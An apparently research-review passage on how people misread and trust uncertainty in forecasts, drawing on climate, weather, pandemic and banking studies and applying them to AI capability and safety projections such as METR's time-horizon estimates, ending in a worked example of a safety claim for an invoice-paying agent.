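Readers can misunderstand a probability or an interval even when a developer reports it correctly. Researchers measure this by showing people a forecast, asking what it means, and comparing the answers with what the forecasters intended or what the data support. Most of the evidence comes from forecasts about the climate, the weather and disease, so applying it to AI requires some judgement.

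### Words and numbers

The UN climate panel (IPCC) gives each of its probability words a numerical definition. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the words that way. They showed 223 people from an American university community 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some slightly altered, and asked them to estimate the probability that the report's authors had in mind. Some participants saw a numerical range beside each word. The others saw only the word, though about half of them could look up the panel's definitions.

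| Term | Panel's definition | Median estimate, word only | Median estimate, word and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

People read the panel's probability words as closer to 50% than the panel intended, especially "very unlikely". Adding numerical ranges to the text reduced the share of estimates outside the panel's definition from 53% to 41%. Narrower ranges, such as 80–90% for one "likely" event, made readers' own ranges narrower.

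*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later survey that found the same pattern in almost 11,000 valid responses across 17 languages. Most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

Where the numbers appear also affects how well readers understand probability words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested 924 people on the scale of probability words that US intelligence agencies use. When the numerical range followed the word in brackets, 66% of readers' interpretations matched the official meaning, compared with 32% when readers had no guidelines. Putting the ranges in a table that readers had to click on, or in a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, made little difference.

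Organisations also define the same word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the climate panel and 60–90% at NATO. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, writers may not notice the problem because each person tends to use a word consistently, even though people differ from one another.

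One remedy is to define the words as people ordinarily use them. Budescu reports that ranges derived from Americans' everyday use of the words matched about 40% of readings in British and Australian samples, compared with 26% for the panel's ranges. Anthropic's verbal risk ratings have no such ranges, so there is no standard for checking a reader's interpretation.

### Do probabilities improve decisions?

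*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) examines whether people make better choices when a weather forecast includes a probability. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes an experiment of this kind in which 304 students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 simulated winter days. Each day they could spend $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting therefore saves money in the long run when the chance of freezing is above one in six, or about 17%.

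All the students saw a forecast temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, and others saw advice from a computer program on whether to salt.

| Information added to the temperature | Average expected loss per decision, compared with the best choice |
|---|---|
| None | $330 |
| Advice | $293 |
| Percentage | $223 |
| Days out of 100 | $205 |

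Among students who began with the more accurate forecasts, those given a probability lost about a third less than those given only a temperature. In this group, results did not differ reliably between the two ways of expressing the probability, or between advice and no added information. Probabilities gave no benefit to students who began with the less accurate forecasts.

The students also handled low probabilities badly. When the chance of freezing was 17–23%, those who knew the probability salted less often than those who did not, even though salting was the better choice. A government might similarly dismiss a 20% chance that a model will cross a danger threshold, even though that risk would justify cheap precautions.

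### Intervals that exaggerate an effect

A confidence interval around an average shrinks as researchers collect more data, but the individual results stay as spread out as before. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) tested whether readers confuse the two. The researchers asked 2,351 people to imagine competing to slide a boulder farther than an equally skilled opponent, for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, instead of 100, but individual slides varied so much that it would win only 57% of the time.

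One group saw 95% confidence intervals, which extended about a metre to each side of the averages. The other saw 95% prediction intervals, which covered most individual slides and extended 30 metres to each side.

| | Average estimated chance of winning | Average price participants would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 86% | 80 |
| Prediction intervals | 67% | 50 |
| Correct answer | 57% | 17.5, for someone who maximises expected winnings |

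The two groups' estimates of the chance of winning differed by 1.29 standard deviations, a very large effect. When the captions explained both kinds of interval, the difference fell to 0.40.

In a second experiment, with 2,400 people, the researchers also tested a better boulder with a true 76% chance of winning. For this boulder, the average estimate rose by only 3 percentage points among people who saw confidence intervals, compared with 10 among those who saw prediction intervals. Animations that showed one pair of slides after another worked about as well as prediction intervals. Zhang, Heck and colleagues report in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* that specialists make the same mistake.

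Readers might make a similar error with METR's intervals. The interval of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describes uncertainty about the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. A reader might think it means that the model nearly always succeeds at tasks shorter than 75 minutes. But METR's fitted curve implies that the model succeeds on about 65% of tasks that take a person 75 minutes and about 35% of those that take 350, because the success rate changes only gradually around the 50% point.

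### Hurricane cones and fan charts

The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone on its maps to show where the centre of a storm may go. The cone widens because forecasts become less accurate further ahead. The centre stays inside the cone about two thirds of the time. The cone's width does not represent the storm's size or strength.

The cone on a hurricane forecast map shows where the storm's center may travel, but many people read it as showing the storm's strength or the area in danger. *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts* (Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff) describes an experiment by Ruginski and colleagues in which participants expected more damage when the cone was wider, apparently because they mistook uncertainty for intensity. In a study by Boone and colleagues, residents were more inclined to evacuate if they lived inside the cone, although dangerous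 wind and flooding can extend well beyond it. When Ruginski's team showed individual storm paths instead of a cone, people expected less damage but also perceived less uncertainty.

A reader of an AI projection could make a similar mistake and take a widening band as a sign that progress will speed up.

The Bank of England began publishing fan charts for inflation in 1996. Shaded bands spread out from the present, and the Bank expected inflation to stay within the whole fan 90% of the time. In 2024, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended that it stop publishing the charts. He argued that they had weak conceptual foundations, received little public attention and conveyed little that the Bank could not say more directly.

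Bernanke wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast. A fan chart shows only how far inflation might stray from that forecast. A scenario, such as one in which wages rise faster than expected, can show why inflation would stray and how the Bank would respond.

The Bank committed to acting on the review. In November 2024 it set out three ways the remaining inflationary pressure might fade, and in May 2025 it published two scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. This change addresses Bernanke's objection that the charts were not useful. However, it doesn't show that the public understands scenarios better, and readers have to guess how likely a scenario is if it comes without a probability.

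### Several forecasts on one chart

A chart can also show each forecast as a separate line. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 480 people to compare this with shaded intervals. The charts used temperature projections from 22 climate models. Some participants saw all 22 lines, some saw nine representative ones, and the others saw a median line with one or two intervals. Participants then chose the picture they thought best matched how the forecasts were spread.

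Separate lines usually worked better than intervals. The difference was largest when the forecasts were evenly spread. In that case, people who saw 22 lines were 64 percentage points more likely to choose correctly than people who saw a 50% and a 95% interval (95% range 43 to 81 points). People who saw intervals tended to assume that the forecasts clustered in the middle, as in a bell curve, and they perceived a narrower range of plausible outcomes.

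The test may have favoured the lines, because the researchers drew the answer options as lines too. When the options showed the spread of forecasts in a single year, some of the advantages became smaller or less certain.

The result matters for AI forecasts that fall into distinct groups. Kokotajlo estimates that the Automated Coder will arrive in about 2029 if growth is superexponential and in 2034 if time horizons double steadily. Readers shown a single interval covering both dates could conclude that 2031 or 2032 is the most likely answer, even if neither assumption makes those years the most likely.

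In a second experiment, with 900 people, the researchers varied the thickness or opacity of nine forecast lines to show how representative each was. Participants still recognised the overall spread, but they perceived a narrower range when the least representative lines were very faint. Fading an unlikely adverse case may therefore lead readers to overlook it.

Charts of COVID-19 forecasts had similar problems. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) asked 1,299 people across three studies whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks. In the first two studies, each person judged 16 charts, which showed between one and 15 forecasts or a 95% interval. People were most likely to predict the wrong trend when they saw the interval. Showing more than nine forecasts brought no further benefit.

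This tests understanding less directly than Zou and colleagues' task does, because someone who reads a forecast correctly will still answer incorrectly if the forecast is wrong. With fewer lines, readers may rely on accidental features of the chart. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues found in *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* that people used the points where lines crossed, or the marks at the lines' ends, to interpret the forecasts.

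The choice of scale can also change readers' impressions. Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, showed 2,549 people the same death data in 34 formats. Charts of the running total affected people's sense of risk consistently, while charts of new deaths in each period had more variable effects. Charts of AI time horizons involve a similar choice, because METR's straight trend line would become an ever steeper curve on an ordinary linear scale.

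Yang and colleagues tested whether a summary can replace separate forecasts. About 300 people used forecasts from ten teams to advise hypothetical friends on whether to send their child back to school during the pandemic. People who saw only the ten forecasts responded differently from those who saw only a summary based on the medians, apparently because a few forecasts were unusually high. After seeing both displays, people gave similar answers regardless of which they had seen first. They understood both displays well, so the initial difference came mainly from what each display left out.

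### When readers take the worst case for the forecast

As the high forecasts in that experiment illustrate, readers may give a published adverse case too much weight or mistake it for the expected result. Probability words can add to this problem. In Budescu and colleagues' experiment, the median reader took "very unlikely" to mean a one in three chance when the text contained no numbers, and a 17% chance even when the text gave the correct range.

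The word "can" is also ambiguous. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen and his colleagues found that people who saw a range of climate projections tended to use "can" for the highest values. A writer who says "Temperatures can rise by 5°C" may therefore mean that 5°C is the top of a range, but readers can't tell that from the sentence.

British officials use the phrase "reasonable worst case" for the worst outcome they consider plausible enough to plan for. In July 2009, they published planning figures for swine flu that included up to 65,000 deaths, and the number made headlines. The pandemic killed 457 people in the UK. A parliamentary committee later recommended that the government also explain the most probable scenario to the public. The episode shows how easily a planning figure can circulate without the likelier outcome beside it, but not how many people misunderstood the phrase.

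Specialists can make the same mistake, as the dispute over the climate pathway RCP8.5 illustrates. Climate researchers designed RCP8.5 as the highest of four greenhouse gas pathways and gave none of them a probability. Many scientific papers and news reports then called it "business as usual", which suggests that it would happen unless governments acted.

In 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that it was misleading to label the RCP8.5 emissions pathway "business as usual". They noted that it required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100 and led to nearly 5°C of warming, while existing policies pointed to about 3°C. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the pathway, which made RCP8.5 useful for planning up to mid-century.

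Both arguments can be partly right, because a pathway can match the past closely and still become unlikely later. Researchers who designed the next set of climate scenarios lowered the top of the range and judged that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor were implausible. Extreme pathways remain useful for testing how the climate or a flood defence would respond. The confusion arose because the original pathways had no probabilities and many users added their own labels.

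METR's worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models could cause the same confusion. Someone who mistook it for the forecast would have expected more than twice the time horizon that GPT-5.4 reached by standard scoring. The phrase "worst case" can also lead readers to think that nothing worse could happen, although the figure left out major breakthroughs.

### Misreadings of METR's time-horizon chart

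In January 2026, one of the main authors of METR's original study listed the misunderstandings that he often encountered. METR's note corrects several that concern what the numbers mean:

| Misreading | Correction |
|---|---|
| A model with a five-hour horizon can work alone for five hours | The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and the model is usually much faster |
| People can hand over any task shorter than the horizon | The model often fails such tasks, and some work is worth automating only at a success rate above 98% |
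| A model that scores 10% higher than another is better | The uncertainty is far larger than 10%, so small differences mean little |
| Doubling the horizon doubles the amount of automation | The remaining failures may be more complex and take people longer to fix |
| A three-year horizon would mean that a model could replace an employee for three years | The test has no tasks that involve repeated contact with a person, so it can't settle this |

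The author could not tell whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, although METR's central estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes. The precise figure may draw attention away from the interval. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) tested four kinds of uncertainty chart with and without the average marked. Marking the average biased people's estimates and decisions only slightly, so removing the central estimate from METR's chart would probably not prevent most of the misreadings.

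Readers also dropped the conditions from METR's projection and applied it beyond software. METR projected that if its results generalised to real software work, AI would within five years be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, many people took this as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years.

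The condition was demanding. METR had rated how "messy" its longer tasks were on a 16-point scale. The tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

METR's list records what one researcher noticed, so it doesn't show how common each mistake is. The experiments measure mistakes more carefully, but they did not use AI forecasts. Their results on probability words probably apply best to AI forecasts, because the same pattern appeared in 17 languages and AI developers use the same words. Readers of AI forecasts are also likely to confuse an average with individual outcomes, because that mistake depends on what an interval measures, not on the chart's subject.

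The road-salting results are a weaker guide because the students made 120 similar decisions and learned the outcome after each one, while an official may act on a single AI forecast and wait a year to find out whether it was right. The COVID-19 charts were also easier to understand than AI charts because they showed deaths, a familiar measure, whereas readers have to learn what a time horizon is before they can interpret the uncertainty around it.

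## Does admitting uncertainty raise or lower trust?

A reader who understands a projection may still not believe it. Scientists, journalists and officials often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make them look incompetent. Researchers have tested whether this fear is justified using official statistics, disease figures and climate predictions, and studies of banks and company forecasts offer further evidence. Very little of this research concerns AI.

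Admitting uncertainty can lower trust in a number while raising trust in its source. Someone who learns that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours should rely less on the estimate, but may think better of METR for publishing the interval.

Good communication raises trust in reliable claims and lowers it in unreliable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic's rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons relied partly on filters that were not running on contractors' conversations. A presentation that made readers trust the rating more would have misled them. Most experiments measure only how much people trust a claim, so they can't show whether a presentation helps people tell reliable claims from unreliable ones.

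### Ranges and vague statements

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough comparison of numerical and verbal uncertainty. In four online experiments, people in the UK read short texts containing an official figure. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others also read, for example, that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated their trust on a seven-point scale. A fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website.

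| Experiment | People | Subject | Effect of a range on trust in the number | Effect of the sentence on trust in the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,122 | Unemployment, tigers or global warming | Not significant | 1.0 point lower |
| 2 | 877 | Unemployment | Not significant | Lower |
| 3 | 1,200 | Change in unemployment | Not significant | About 0.5 points lower |
| 4 | 1,050 | Migration | Not significant | 0.6 points lower |
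| 5 (BBC News) | 1,531 | Unemployment rate | Not significant | Not tested |

In the combined data from the first four experiments, a range did slightly lower trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, while the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source, but the sentence reduced it by 0.21 standard deviations. People's views on immigration affected how much they trusted the migration figure, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

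In the third experiment, trust in the number fell when people read that unemployment had dropped by "116,000 (±99,000)", but not when they read the same interval as a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The ± format did not significantly lower trust in the fourth experiment, so this result may not be reliable.

In the BBC experiment in October 2019, the website randomly showed readers one of three versions of a news article. The unemployment rate appeared as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range considered the figure less certain, but they did not trust it or the statisticians any less. The word "estimated" on its own made no clear difference. The participants were real news readers, but they had chosen to take part, and the range was narrow. The BBC also did not test an explicit sentence about uncertainty, which had caused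 most of the loss of trust in the other experiments.

The second experiment also showed some people a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide, but the width had little effect on how uncertain they thought the figure was. Doubling the width did not clearly reduce trust either. This is reassuring for statisticians who worry about losing credibility, but it also suggests that readers do not trust a precise estimate much more than a less precise one. The researchers think people may need more context to judge whether a range is wide.

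All five experiments concerned facts about the past or present, so their results apply most directly to measurements, such as the time horizon of an existing model.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested how stating uncertainty affects trust in both present facts and projections. Their first study, of 10,519 people in 12 countries in spring 2020, used an estimate of a present fact. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. Adding a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and in its source by 0.12.

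The second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, included a projection. Half the participants read the average number of daily deaths in the past week (555, range 439 to 698). The others read the number expected in the coming week (591, range 371 to 1,081). The range did not significantly change trust in the number or its source in either case. The verbal statement again reduced trust in the number, but not in the source. People who saw no such statement found the projection more uncertain than the current figure, but did not trust it less.

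The second study was too small to reliably detect a loss of trust as slight as the one in the first. It also looked only one week ahead, whereas AI developers project months or years ahead.

### A sea-level prediction with a worst case

An experiment on sea-level rise is closer to the case of AI projections because it combined a long-range prediction, an adverse case and an admission that the adverse case might not cover everything. Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Giesbrecht dates the survey to 2013 in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts*, and the results appeared in 2019.

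Each person read one of six messages. The simplest said that scientists expected the oceans to rise about four feet over the next 100 years. A second added that the rise could be as much as seven feet, and a third gave both a best case of one foot and a worst case of seven. The other three repeated these but added that storm surges could reach 20 feet and flood cities, and that storms could make the damage from rising seas worse in unpredictable ways.

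*Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that the message with a best and a worst case raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points compared with the simple estimate. When the storm passage followed the same range, the share was 4.9 points lower than with the simple estimate, and so almost 13 points lower than with the range alone. The pattern was the same across education levels and political parties.

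Giesbrecht reports that the storm passage had no effect when it followed the simple estimate or the estimate with only a worst case. The researchers suggest that the passage drew attention to the worst case. Another possible explanation is that a range from one to seven feet seems to cover all the possibilities, so readers lose confidence when they learn that it does not.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the storm passage admitted uncertainty but also made the message longer and described a new and frightening danger. A dry sentence about unknown factors might have had a smaller effect. The sizes of the effects are also uncertain. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 196 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups could be as large as ten percentage points.

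METR's bound on OpenAI's models had a similar structure to the message that Howe's participants trusted least. METR gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes and added that an exceptional breakthrough could invalidate it. If readers react as those participants did, METR could have gained trust by leaving out the warning. But the warning was true, and trend breaks have been a major source of error in AI forecasts, so without it readers would have trusted the bound more than they should.

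In the Stanford News article, Howe suggests that scientists could highlight uncertainty with predictable bounds without overwhelming the public with factors nobody can quantify. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, an account by one of the researchers, presents the work as a study of persuasion, and Howe's suggestion may be good advice for persuading people that a well-established problem is serious. In a safety assessment, however, the factors nobody can quantify may be the main reason for caution.

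Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the same messages, and related experiments have had conflicting results. In 2016, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc found that adding uncertainty estimates to climate projections increased trust in them. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number, and in their own studies, communicating uncertainty never increased trust.

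Another experiment on climate projections failed to replicate, which is a further reason for caution. Two researchers had reported that people were more convinced by a definite temperature rise at an uncertain date than by an uncertain rise at a definite date. Both later joined a team that tried to confirm this. *Does ‘When’ really feel more certain than ‘If’?* (Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team found no difference between the two formats in either of two new studies. AI developers face the same choice when they decide whether to project what AI will be able to do by a given date or when it will reach a given capability.

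### Trust after a forecast turns out wrong

Most of these experiments measured trust before anyone knew the outcome. A developer that publishes projections regularly will sometimes be wrong, and how it expressed a forecast may then affect how much credibility it loses.

Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark studied how people judge an expert who calls an event unlikely when the event then happens. People tended to see the prediction as an error, even though events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The expert lost the least credibility when the prediction had given the probability as a number, whether a single figure or a range.

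In Joslyn and LeClerc's road-salting experiments, probabilities also increased people's trust in temperature forecasts. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who had seen only a temperature grew reluctant to take precautions, and including probabilities reduced this effect.

In a later experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, people were less likely to follow advice to salt the roads when it had produced many false alarms, and slightly reducing the number of false alarms did little to help. Adding a probability improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. Warnings about AI would face the same problem. A danger with a 20% chance of appearing by a given date will usually not appear by then, so a warning without a probability will usually look like a false alarm.

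Earnings guidance, a company's forecast of its own profits, is another useful comparison because the company, like an AI developer, has inside information and an interest in how readers react. In 1999, Eric Hirst, Lisa Koonce and Jeffrey Miller tested guidance given as a single figure or as a range. They found that investors' reactions to the format depended on how accurate the company's earlier forecasts had been.

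Robert Libby, Hun-Tong Tan and James Hunton ran experiments in 2006 with financial analysts, who received earnings guidance as a single figure, a narrow range or a wide range. The form of the guidance did not affect the analysts' own forecasts at first, but it did after the company announced its actual earnings and they could see how far off the guidance had been. These studies measured forecasts and confidence more than trust, but they suggest that an experiment that stops before the outcome is known can miss the effect of a range. They also suggest that readers need a developer's past record to interpret its next projection, and few AI developers publish such a record.

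### What bank stress tests show about adverse cases

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. The United States published stress test results in May 2009, and European authorities did so in July 2010, to reassure investors who did not trust the banks' own accounts.

| | United States, 2009 | Europe, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
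| Who set the adverse scenario | Federal banking supervisors | The European Central Bank and the European Commission |
| Who ran the test | The same supervisors, using data from the banks | National supervisors, each testing its own country's banks |
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 |
| Banks that needed more capital | 10 | 7 |
| Total shortfall | $75 billion | €3.5 billion |
| Support for banks that could not raise the money | The US Treasury promised to provide it | No common European fund for banks |

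The American supervisors published their estimate of each bank's losses. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later studied the banks' share prices and found that investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would need capital, but not how much. Shares fell most at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected. Supervisors could therefore publish bad news about individual banks and still restore confidence in the banks as a group. Nine of the ten banks with shortfalls raised the money without further government help.

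In Europe, the adverse scenario left out much of what investors feared. In 2010 they worried that governments such as Greece's would not repay their debts. The test counted losses on government bonds that banks held for trading, but not on those they planned to keep until repayment, which made up most of their holdings. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

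The European test still gave investors useful information because most of the banks disclosed how much government debt they held. Analysts could then calculate the losses that the official adverse scenario had excluded, which made it easier to see that the scenario was too mild.

The harsher scenario is too simple an explanation for the American test's success. The scenario assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009, below the actual 9.3%. Other parts were more severe, including a 22% fall in house prices that year. The Treasury's promise also meant that a bad result would lead to new capital instead of a collapse. American bank shares had begun to recover in March, two months before the results, so the test was not the only cause of the improvement. Two cases are too few to separate these influences.

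The European test is a warning to AI developers against adverse cases that omit the danger readers care about most. If readers fear a sudden jump in capability, a "worst case" that assumes steady progress will not reassure them for long. The American test suggests that readers may also want to know what will happen if the bad case occurs. For example, a developer could say that it will stop using a model internally if the model crosses a given threshold.

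### Trust in AI developers' safety claims

No published experiment appears to have compared how people respond to a developer's projection of capability or safety with and without a range, an adverse case or an outside review. No one has tested how trust changes after such a projection fails, or whether officials respond differently from the general public. The closest evidence comes from opinion polls and from experiments with warnings and labels.

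AI companies start from a low level of trust. In May 2025, Gallup found that 31% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023, but its 2026 survey found that trust had declined again. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% of American adults think rules drafted by the industry are mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% think they are mainly designed to protect the public.

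The British results may not fully apply when a company with something to sell admits uncertainty, because the BBC's readers gave the statisticians behind the unemployment figure an average trust rating of 5.3 out of 7. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* describes earlier research in which people often attributed uncertainty about a risk to the experts' self-interest or incompetence.

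Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested admissions of risk in a preregistered experiment with 500 American adults, reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. Participants viewed sample conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. The control group saw the usual short disclaimer with the conversations, while the others first read cards about specific risks, with examples of bad answers. Some cards also explained how such errors arise.

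The cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. But people's average confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot was 3.85, not significantly different from 3.97 in the control group. The cards made people less willing to choose a chatbot over a web search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

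The lower trust may have been an improvement, since many people overestimate chatbots. The experiment can't show this, because the researchers did not measure whether people relied on good answers and rejected bad ones. The experiment also concerned existing products, so it is only indirect evidence of how people would react to a developer's claims about a future model.

### Does outside review help?

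Verasight found that 89% of American adults support independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release, and the same share want companies to publish safety-test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites research from several other industries in which audits made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting alone did.

Experiments with certification labels give mixed results. In *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that a seal of approval generally did not change people's trust in an AI system. It increased trust only among people who trusted the organisation that issued it.

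de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found much larger effects in three experiments. They asked people to imagine using a fictional AI system, such as one that screens job applications. In the second experiment, a simple "trustworthy AI" label raised trust in the system's competence by about two points on a seven-point scale, and a label that also listed seven principles raised it by 2.6. The participants in that experiment were a convenience sample. In a more representative British sample of 846 people, the label with the principles raised trust by about 0.8 points.

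Seeing a labelled system also made people trust an unlabelled one less. The researchers had told participants that the second system had no label, which real companies rarely do. Without such a statement, a company may lose little trust by staying silent. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with labels indicating low, medium or high trustworthiness. People rated products without a label about the same as those with a medium one. A company whose product would earn a low rating could therefore gain by leaving off the label. The labels changed people's trust in the products but not their opinion of the brands, so trust in a claim and trust in its source can differ for AI too.

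None of the labelled products existed, so the labels raised trust without evidence that the trust was deserved. Zhou and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which certificates raised people's trust in an AI system before they used it but made them less vigilant.

A similar problem could affect reviews of developers' safety claims. METR accepted Anthropic's August 2026 misalignment rating only as its best guess, and thought the company's report was not enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. Someone who hears only that METR agreed may trust the rating more than METR does. Nobody has tested how redactions, such as those Anthropic made to METR's evidence, affect a review's credibility.

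## What should a report of projected performance contain?

Readers can judge a projection only if they can work out what would make it wrong. A developer should therefore report, in this order:

1. The claim, in terms precise enough to fail, because nobody can score a vague one.
2. Its dates and scope, because a failure rate means little until readers know which model, users and safeguards it covers.
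3. The base case, which shows how the developer gets from its evidence to the claim.
4. The assumptions, with the name of whoever verified each one, because readers should rely less on an assumption that only the developer has checked.
5. The adverse cases, which show how much worse the result becomes when assumptions fail, alone and together.
6. The break-even point, which lets readers who dislike the developer's cases try their own values.
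7. The observations that would make the developer withdraw the claim, because after a bad result it will be tempted to explain the result away.
8. The score of its earlier claims, because a record of past errors helps readers decide how far to trust the new claim.

A report should give the probability of each projected event as a number and define the event precisely. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts the episode and adds that the event must be specified as carefully as the probability. People know what 70% means, but many are unsure whether a 70% chance of rain refers to the time, the area or the chance of any rain at the weather station.

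### A worked example

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays invoices for other businesses. The company claims that from January to June 2027 the agent will have fewer than 1 severe failure in 10,000 tasks. Each invoice is one task. A severe failure is a wrong payment of more than $10,000 or a leak of a customer's bank details. The claim covers version 3 of the agent with its payment limits switched on, including when it receives forged invoices.

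The company ran 60,000 tests and found no severe failures. By the rule of three, the upper 95% bound is 3/60,000, or 50 per million, which is half the limit. The bound depends on four assumptions:

| Assumption | Who verified it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are independent | The company | It used no invoice twice |
| The tests resemble real use | Nobody outside the company | An AI model wrote 30,000 of the invoices |
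| Graders notice every severe failure | An outside auditor | Graders caught all 500 errors that the auditor had planted |
| The agent and its safeguards stay the same for six months | Nobody can yet | The company has promised to announce any change |

The second assumption is the weakest. If results on the AI-written invoices don't carry over to real ones, only 30,000 tests count and the bound doubles. Conditions in real use, such as blurred scans and determined fraudsters, could also make failures more common than in the tests.

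| Case | Tests that count | Field failure rate compared with tests | Upper bound per million tasks | Do the tests support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 60,000 | Same | 50 | Yes |
| Half the tests resemble real use | 30,000 | Same | 100 | At the limit |
| Harder field conditions | 60,000 | Double | 100 | At the limit |
| Both problems, with worse field conditions | 30,000 | Triple | 300 | No |

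The last row means that, under those assumptions, the tests can't rule out a rate of 300 failures in a million tasks, not that the agent will fail that often.

If n tests count and field conditions multiply the failure rate by k, the bound is 3k/n, which stays under the limit as long as k is less than n/30,000. With all 60,000 tests counted, the claim fails once field conditions double the rate. With 45,000 it fails at 1.5 times, and with 30,000 it fails even if field conditions leave the rate unchanged. By the same formula, the company would need more than 180,000 failure-free tests of the same mix to support its claim even in the harshest case.

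To decide whether to withdraw the claim, the company has the auditor check 100,000 randomly chosen real invoices in January. If the auditor finds five or more severe failures, the upper bound from real use is above 100 per million, so the data no longer show that the agent is within the limit. Showing that the agent is over the limit, at the same level of confidence, would take 16 failures. Withdrawing the claim at five rather than 16 puts the burden of proof on the company instead of its customers. However, this stricter rule can trigger a withdrawal even when the agent is within the limit. This would happen more than half the time if the agent's true rate were 50 per million, and about one time in 20 if it were 20 per million.

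Finally, the company reports how accurate its earlier bounds were. It published a similar bound for each of four earlier versions, and the real failure rates were 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 2.5 times the bound. If the new version's rate is also 2.5 times its bound, there will be 125 failures per million, which is over the limit. Four results are too few to estimate the probability of such a miss, but they suggest that the company's twofold margin may be too small.

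### The same result for two readers

A summary for the public could read:

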